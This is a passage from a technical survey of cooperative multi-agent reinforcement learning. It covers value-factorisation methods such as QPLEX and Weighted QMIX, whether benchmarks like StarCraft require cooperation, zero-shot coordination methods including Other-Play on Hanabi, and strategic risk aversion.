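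$$Q(s,a) \le \sum_i Q_i(s,a_i) \le \sum_i Q_i(s,\hat a_i) = Q(s,\hat a).$$

In Son and colleagues' test on the 8/−12/0 game, the sum of the agents' individual values was 8.00 at the optimum and about 6.1 or less elsewhere, so both agents chose action 1. The practical algorithm enforces the conditions only through penalties in its training loss, so a trained network may violate them. A stricter variant, QTRAN-alt, requires the sum to match the joint value for more joint actions.

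QPLEX builds IGM into the network itself. It splits each agent's value into the value of its best action and an advantage $A_i$, which is zero for that action and negative or zero for the others. The joint value is

$$Q_{tot}(s,a) = V_{tot}(s) + \sum_i \lambda_i(s,a)\,A_i(s,a_i), \qquad \lambda_i(s,a) > 0.$$

The multipliers $\lambda_i$ can differ for every joint action, so QPLEX is not restricted to QMIX's fixed ranking. In the 8/−12/0 game, suppose both agents have an advantage of 0 for action 1 and −1 for the others. A multiplier of 20 for agent 2 at (1, 2) gives $8-20=-12$, and multipliers of 4 for both agents at (2, 2) give $8-4-4=0$. Wang and colleagues prove that QPLEX can represent every joint value function that satisfies IGM if its networks are large enough. In their theoretical paper, they also prove that Q-learning with this full class of functions converges to the optimal values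 if the data include every joint action and each fit is exact.

Gradual training may not produce an exact fit. If both agents start out preferring action 2, QPLEX cannot value any joint action above (2, 2). Its best fit under uniform data assigns a value of 4 to both (1, 1) and (2, 2), with an error of 32. If only agent 1 switches its preference to action 1, the smallest possible error rises to 205, and it falls to zero only when agent 2 switches as well. This is the original coordination problem in another form, because both agents' values must change together to improve the fit. Tao and colleagues likewise find that QPLEX can have several suboptimal stable points.

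### Results from 2019 to 2021

When trained on uniform data, QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX found the optimum in the harder matrix game, but VDN and QMIX did not. Predator-prey tasks add movement and limit what each agent can see. In Son and colleagues' version, predators receive a reward of 1 if at least two catch a prey together and a penalty if one catches it alone. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or more, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. At a penalty of 1.5, the basic version of QTRAN never achieved a positive reward, but QTRAN-alt's score was still rising after 10 million steps.

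Rashid and colleagues tested the methods on a task with eight predators and a penalty of 2. QMIX and QPLEX both failed, even though QPLEX can represent the values the task needs. Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN. The additional, unrestricted network could also hurt performance. On the StarCraft map "corridor", Weighted QMIX did worse than QMIX with the same long exploration schedule until Rashid and colleagues changed that network's architecture.

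The ranking was different across 17 StarCraft combat tasks. Wang and colleagues found that QPLEX's median win rate was on average at least 10 percentage points higher than the other methods', while Weighted QMIX was about level with QMIX and QTRAN came last. They suggest that QTRAN performs poorly because it enforces IGM only approximately, so agents that follow their individual values collect poor data.

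### Newer methods and tests

Tao and colleagues' own method, multi-round value factorisation, does not try to find the optimum in a single fit. After each round, it replaces the joint values by their improvement over the joint action $a^{k-1}$ that the last round selected:

$$\max\{Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^{k-1}),\,0\}.$$

If the first round in the 8/−12/0 game selects a joint action worth 0, the next round's target is 8 at the optimum and 0 everywhere else. Clipping has removed the penalties, so even plain averaging now favours action 1. In the climbing game, if the agents had selected the equilibrium worth 7, the next target would be 4 at the optimum and 0 elsewhere. Tao and colleagues prove that an ideal QMIX with little enough exploration does not settle on an action with the lowest target, so each round must improve on the last until the agents reach the optimum. The proof relies on accurate joint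 values, even for joint actions that the agents rarely try.

Tests of the new method used random games in which few joint actions give a positive reward. With three agents and five actions each, it always found the optimum, while QMIX earned close to the smallest positive reward and QTRAN and Weighted QMIX earned moderate ones. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions give a positive reward, which were too few to find reliably, although the new method still did best.

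In a predator-prey task with eight agents, every method did well without a penalty. At a penalty of 2, Weighted QMIX still performed adequately. At 5, the multi-round method performed best, while agents trained with the older methods mostly avoided capturing prey and earned about 0. The multi-round method was also among the best on six StarCraft maps, QMIX on three and QPLEX on one. QPLEX, which had led in an earlier comparison, was among the worst on three maps.

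In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) take the simpler step of removing QMIX's monotonic restriction. They tested this with epsilon-greedy data on a version of the matrix game that has a payoff of 12 in place of 8. The unrestricted network learned the payoffs correctly, and both agents valued action 1 highest. Standard QMIX estimated the value of the optimal joint action at −12 and chose a joint action worth 0.

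Hu and colleagues explain this with a theorem that gradient descent moves away from any solution that fits every payoff but ranks the wrong joint action first. The theorem cannot hold as stated, because its loss is a weighted sum of squared errors. This loss is never negative, so a perfect fit is already a minimum, and gradient descent has no way to reduce the loss further. The proof also assumes that some agent can improve the reward by changing only its own action, which is false when both agents play 2 in this game. The experimental result therefore lacks a theoretical explanation.

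The unrestricted method also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three difficult StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs each. The version tested there also used a different update rule and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so the comparison does not show how much removing the restriction contributed.

### Exploring together

Centralised training also lets agents coordinate their exploration, which made the largest difference in Bab and Brafman's experiments. Tao and colleagues fit $Q_{tot}$ using a rule that randomises the whole joint action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise keeps every agent's preferred action. Suppose two agents with three actions each prefer action 2, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. This rule produces (1, 1) with probability $0.1/9$, or 1.1 per cent. If the agents explored separately, the probability would be $(0.1/3)^2$, or 0.11 per cent.

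In tasks with many states, researchers often add a novelty bonus to the team reward, as Hu and colleagues did. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) argue that this can break coordination, because when one agent's exploration lowers the team's reward, its partners mistake the drop for failure and retreat to safer behaviour. Their method, EFXplorer, instead maximises novelty provided the team's return does not fall below that of a reference policy. Each update uses the smaller of the joint action's task advantage and the amount by which an agent's novelty exceeds a target, so novelty does not affect the update when the task advantage is smaller.

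EFXplorer outperformed strong baselines on three sets of cooperative tasks. However, its guarantee relies on a strict condition that permits only joint actions no worse than the reference policy. This condition protects coordination agents have already found but, like Kuba and colleagues' sequential updates, can keep them at the climbing game's equilibrium worth 7. The practical algorithm applies the condition only approximately, so agents may still try riskier joint actions.

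### Whether popular benchmarks require cooperation

High scores on a benchmark are evidence of coordination only if the task requires it. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, on which most of these methods have been evaluated, is a weak test of the failures seen in the matrix games. Tao and colleagues note that a single agent's action in one time step has little effect on the outcome of a battle, so the joint values are nearly monotonic. This may be why Weighted QMIX's advantage in predator-prey did not appear in StarCraft.

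*Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) collects further evidence. De Witt and colleagues found that on StarCraft, independent learners could match or beat methods that learn joint values. Ellis and colleagues found that on many maps, a policy that receives only the current time step, with no information about allies or enemies, still wins some battles. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) treats conventions that agents develop during joint training as a possible sign that a benchmark doesn't test the reasoning it was meant to.

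If agents can succeed at a task without observations, they need not respond to what their partners do. The task may still require cooperation, because agents trained together could memorise a coordinated sequence of actions. Ellis and colleagues redesigned the maps to make observations matter, but *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) points out that they gave no way to measure how much. That paper proposes separate measures of whether agents need memory, whether they use one another's private information, and whether they coordinate.

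Molinghen and colleagues instead generate tasks that provably require cooperation. In their grid world, agents must reach exits while avoiding coloured lasers. An agent can safely block a laser of its own colour so that others can pass, but earns no reward for doing so. The researchers translate each layout's rules into a logical formula and use a solver to check whether the agents can win within a time limit without helping one another. If they cannot, winning within that limit requires cooperation.

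They trained five algorithms and tested them on layouts the agents had not seen. When agents could win without cooperating, the whole team succeeded in up to 78.8 per cent of attempts. When cooperation was necessary, the rate was at most 0.4 per cent, although on average up to 29.4 per cent of agents reached an exit. A score based on individual exits would therefore overstate how well these teams cooperated. The cause could be poor exploration, since blocking a laser earns no reward, or poor transfer to new layouts, so the results do not show that the agents' value functions were at fault.

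## Partners trained separately

The guarantees so far mostly cover agents that learn together. In practice an agent may have to work with a partner from another training run, with no chance for either to retrain first. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, and they measure it with two scores. In self-play, agents play with the partners they trained with. In cross-play, they play with partners from other runs. If runs $A$ and $B$ each produce a joint policy for two agents, their cross-play score is

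$$\tfrac12\big[J(\pi_1^A,\pi_2^B)+J(\pi_1^B,\pi_2^A)\big].$$

This score can be low even if both runs found an optimal joint policy. This doesn't happen in the climbing game, which has only one optimum. In the penalty game, half of the runs should settle on action 1 and half on action 3. Agents from separate runs then match half the time and earn $(10+k)/2$ on average, which is −45 at $k=-100$.

### The lever game

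*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers. They receive a reward of 1 if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

Agents that train together have no reason to settle for the 0.9-point lever, so each run ends on one of the nine 1-point levers and the agents score 1 in self-play. In cross-play, where agents from separate runs are paired, they match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They could score 0.9 every time by pulling the tenth lever, which each agent can recognise from its payoff alone. But both agents pulling that lever is a suboptimal equilibrium, so agents trained with a method that always reaches an optimal equilibrium never choose it.

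The best lever also depends on how the partner was trained. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to pick one of the 1-point levers at random. The 0.9 lever earns nothing with these partners, and is the right choice only if the partner was also designed to play with strangers.

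### Training against relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the rewards and all the probabilities unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. Other-Play looks for the joint policy that does best when a random symmetry relabels the partner's part:

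$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big].$$

If both agents always pull lever 3, relabelling spreads the partner's choice evenly over nine levers, and the policy scores 1/9. Relabelling never moves the tenth lever, so pulling it scores 0.9. At the start of every training episode, the designer picks a random relabelling for each agent and shows that agent the game in its own labels. Any self-play learner can train this way.

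Hu and colleagues argue that Other-Play is the best learning rule for designers to agree on if they share no labels. Without shared labels, a designer cannot favour one relabelled version of a policy over another, and Other-Play picks the policy that does best under this restriction. A convention such as "pull the first lever" would earn more, but it requires the designers to number the levers the same way. Other-Play works only if every designer knows the game's symmetries and uses the same rule.

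In the penalty game, the only relabelling of actions that preserves the payoffs swaps actions 1 and 3 for both agents. Under Other-Play, matching on action 1 is therefore worth $(10+k)/2$ and matching on action 2 is worth 2, so the agents choose action 2 if $k$ is below −6. Action 2 is then the best that agents meeting as strangers can do, although ending on it is a failure for agents that learn together.

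### Hanabi within and across runs

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and try to play five cards of each colour in order, for at most 25 points. Agents that train together can develop secret meanings for hints. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

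Swapping the colours leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, which gives $5! = 120$ symmetries. The base learner was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method. Some versions had an extra task, predicting whether each card was safe to play or discard. Each method produced 12 pairs of agents, from four network designs with three runs each. The average scores were:

| Method | Within runs | Across runs |
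|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely hurt play between partners from the same training run and greatly improved play between partners from different runs. The prediction task alone helped even more, although it doesn't use symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about the cards.

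Some secret conventions also survived relabelling. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so swapping them does not change it.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a high cross-play score did not ensure good play with people.

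### When symmetries leave a tie

The main objection to Other-Play is that someone has to supply the symmetries, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding them is as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. Even with all the symmetries, several incompatible policies can be optimal under Other-Play.

Treutlein and colleagues show this with two levers and two rounds. The agents earn 1 for matching and −1 for mismatching in each round, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. Because they cannot tell the levers apart, they choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they mismatch, they choose at random again. Either plan earns 0.5 on average, the most possible under Other-Play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always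 mismatch after a match and average −0.5. If half the runs learn each plan, the average cross-play score is zero.

Treutlein and colleagues use a shared rule to choose between tied policies. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, ranks them with the same randomly initialised neural network, and keeps the top-ranked one. The researchers prove that an ideal version of this method is optimal when designers share no labels, and in their tests the method came close to the best possible score. However, they consider it unsatisfactory because sharing an arbitrary ranking is itself a convention. They would let designers share only general ideas, such as "repeat what worked", but admit that the line between these and implementation details is vague.

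Designers who share only an idea will also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters for Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative memory card game. They varied details such as the network type and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 implementations that played well with their own partners. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between agents from the same implementation and 4.85 between agents from different ones, so these details made no meaningful difference. The test covered one game and one underlying learner, and a single team wrote all the implementations.

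### Methods that need no list of symmetries

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) responds to the first objection with k-level reasoning, in which agents at each level learn to play with agents from the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this idea, but it scored at most 2.48 across runs at levels one to five.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) instead reward agents for acting randomly during training. They add $\alpha$ times the gradient of the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the ordinary policy gradient. They prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, tabular policies trained with exact gradients reach the same joint policy from every starting point. That policy must treat symmetric actions alike, because otherwise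 swapping the actions' labels would produce a second solution. After training, each agent always plays its most likely action.

Their example has payoff rows (2, −2, 1), (−2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Ordinary runs settle on action 1 or action 2, earning 2 in self-play and averaging 0 in cross-play. When $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, every run favours action 3 and earns 1 with any partner.

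This method brings back relative overgeneralisation, because strong randomness makes each agent judge its actions against a nearly random partner. In the climbing game, both agents would favour action 3 and earn 5, although the optimum worth 11 poses no problem for separate runs. The method would even fail in the lever game, because against a uniformly random partner each 1-point lever earns 0.1 on average and the distinctive lever only 0.09. Forkel and colleagues found that the method produced very poor policies in Yokai.

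In Hanabi, high-entropy agents from separate training runs play well together. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) measured 24.48 points for partners from the same run and 24.43 for partners from different runs. The ordinary learner, which has less randomness, scored 24.53 and 15.63. But with bots trained on records of human games, the high-entropy agents scored only 11.64, less than the ordinary learner's 13.60, so separate runs can agree on a way of playing that other partners do not share.

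Chirra and colleagues had large language models write a policy as a program, test it in self-play and revise it. They instructed the models to maximise their programs' scores with independently written partners. Across six layouts of the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs from GPT-6 Astra averaged about 170 points in cross-play, compared with 15 for Other-Play. Some layouts require partners to form a convention during play, which earlier methods could not do.

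In Hanabi, the programs scored lower than the best neural learners. Chirra and colleagues therefore gave GPT-6 Astra a written set of human conventions and trained a neural network partly to imitate the resulting program. The network scored 24.14 with partners from other training runs and 21.75 with bots trained on human games.

Language models share much of their training data, which may give separately written programs common conventions, but shared data is not always enough. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave older models a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and its partner must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The first agent can signal with a light at no penalty, or take a penalty of 5 to show its partner the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean cat, while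 GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each treated its own reading as the natural one. The models consistently took the guaranteed 5 when they were given a shared statement of coordination principles.

### Strategic risk aversion

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, prepare agents for unfamiliar partners by training them against worse versions of their current ones. Let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s strategy and $x_{-i}$ its partners' strategies. A strategically risk-averse agent maximises

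$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i,x_{-i})=\min_p\Big[U_i(x_i,p)+\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p,x_{-i})\Big],$$

where $U_i$ is its ordinary expected payoff and $p$ is a hypothetical strategy for the partners. The KL divergence measures how far $p$ departs from what the partners actually do. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the agent takes its partners as they are. A larger $\tau$ makes it prepare for more harmful departures. The agents also receive a bonus for randomness.

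Qu and colleagues' games are not strictly common-interest games, because each agent subtracts a private cost of effort from the shared reward and so is tempted to leave the work to others. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away, and each pays for its own force. At an ordinary equilibrium, each robot pushes with an average force of 1/3. With $\tau=1$ and a randomness weight of 1, each pushes with a force of 0.4, which brings the object closer to the target. Qu and colleagues prove that in games of this type the expected shared reward rises with $\tau$, within a permitted range. For another class of two-agent games, they prove that enough risk aversion keeps the gap between the agents' costs below any given size. Common-interest games have no private costs, so neither theorem implies an improvement there.

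Qu and colleagues' learning algorithm, SRPO, trains each agent with an adversary that tries to lower the agent's reward while staying close to its partners' behaviour. They compared it with independent PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. In a small cooking task that penalised each agent for its own movement, all 30 PPO runs ended with one agent doing the work and the other avoiding it. When two idle agents from separate runs were paired, they achieved little. With SRPO, both agents worked, and they did about as well with new partners as with their own. Changing partners also reduced performance less with SRPO than with PPO in a small version of Hanabi and in a chasing game whose two chasers share a reward. In exchange, SRPO performed slightly worse during training in the chasing game.

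Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of language models to solve school mathematics problems by debate. When they paired models of different sizes, SRPO raised the share of problems that both answered correctly by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, with the largest gain from 71.0 to 84.8 per cent. These results are preliminary because each model had only one training run per method. SRPO also takes about twice as long to train as PPO unless the agents can share policies.

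Risk aversion does not by itself solve the lever game. If an agent's training partner pulls lever 3 with probability 0.99 and $\tau=10$, lever 3 has a risk-adjusted value of 0.46 and every other lever has a value near zero. The agent stays with lever 3, and a separate run can settle on another lever. Qu and colleagues prove that a two-agent matrix game has a single equilibrium if risk aversion and randomness are both strong enough. A single equilibrium would remove the arbitrary choice between levers, but the theorem does not guarantee that the agents would earn a high reward.

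### Caution with strangers, optimism in training

For a single action, the risk-averse value is $-\frac1\tau\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\tau r}$, where the expectation is over the partners' choices. This is Zhang and colleagues' optimistic formula with the sign of $\beta$ reversed. In the climbing game, with a uniformly random partner and $\beta=0.2$, the optimistic formula ranked action 1 highest. With the same partner and $\tau=0.2$, the risk-averse formula gives agent 1's three actions values of −24.5, −24.5 and 1.2, so the agent strongly prefers action 3, the safe one.

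Risk aversion would also slow the agents' progress from there to better joint actions. If agent 2 mostly plays action 3, a risk-averse agent 1 with $\tau=0.2$ switches to action 2 only if agent 2 explores less than about 0.03 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that averages its rewards switches if agent 2 explores less than 8 per cent of the time.

Optimism helps agents that learn together because a partner whose action causes a penalty can later learn to match, which a partner with a fixed policy cannot do. Suppose agent 1 in the climbing game meets a stranger who has learned to play either action 1 or action 2. Agent 1 should play action 1 only if it believes the probability that the stranger will play action 1 is above 73 per cent, and action 2 only if it believes that probability is below 19 per cent. Between those thresholds, its best choice is action 3, which earns nothing but avoids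 the risk of −30.
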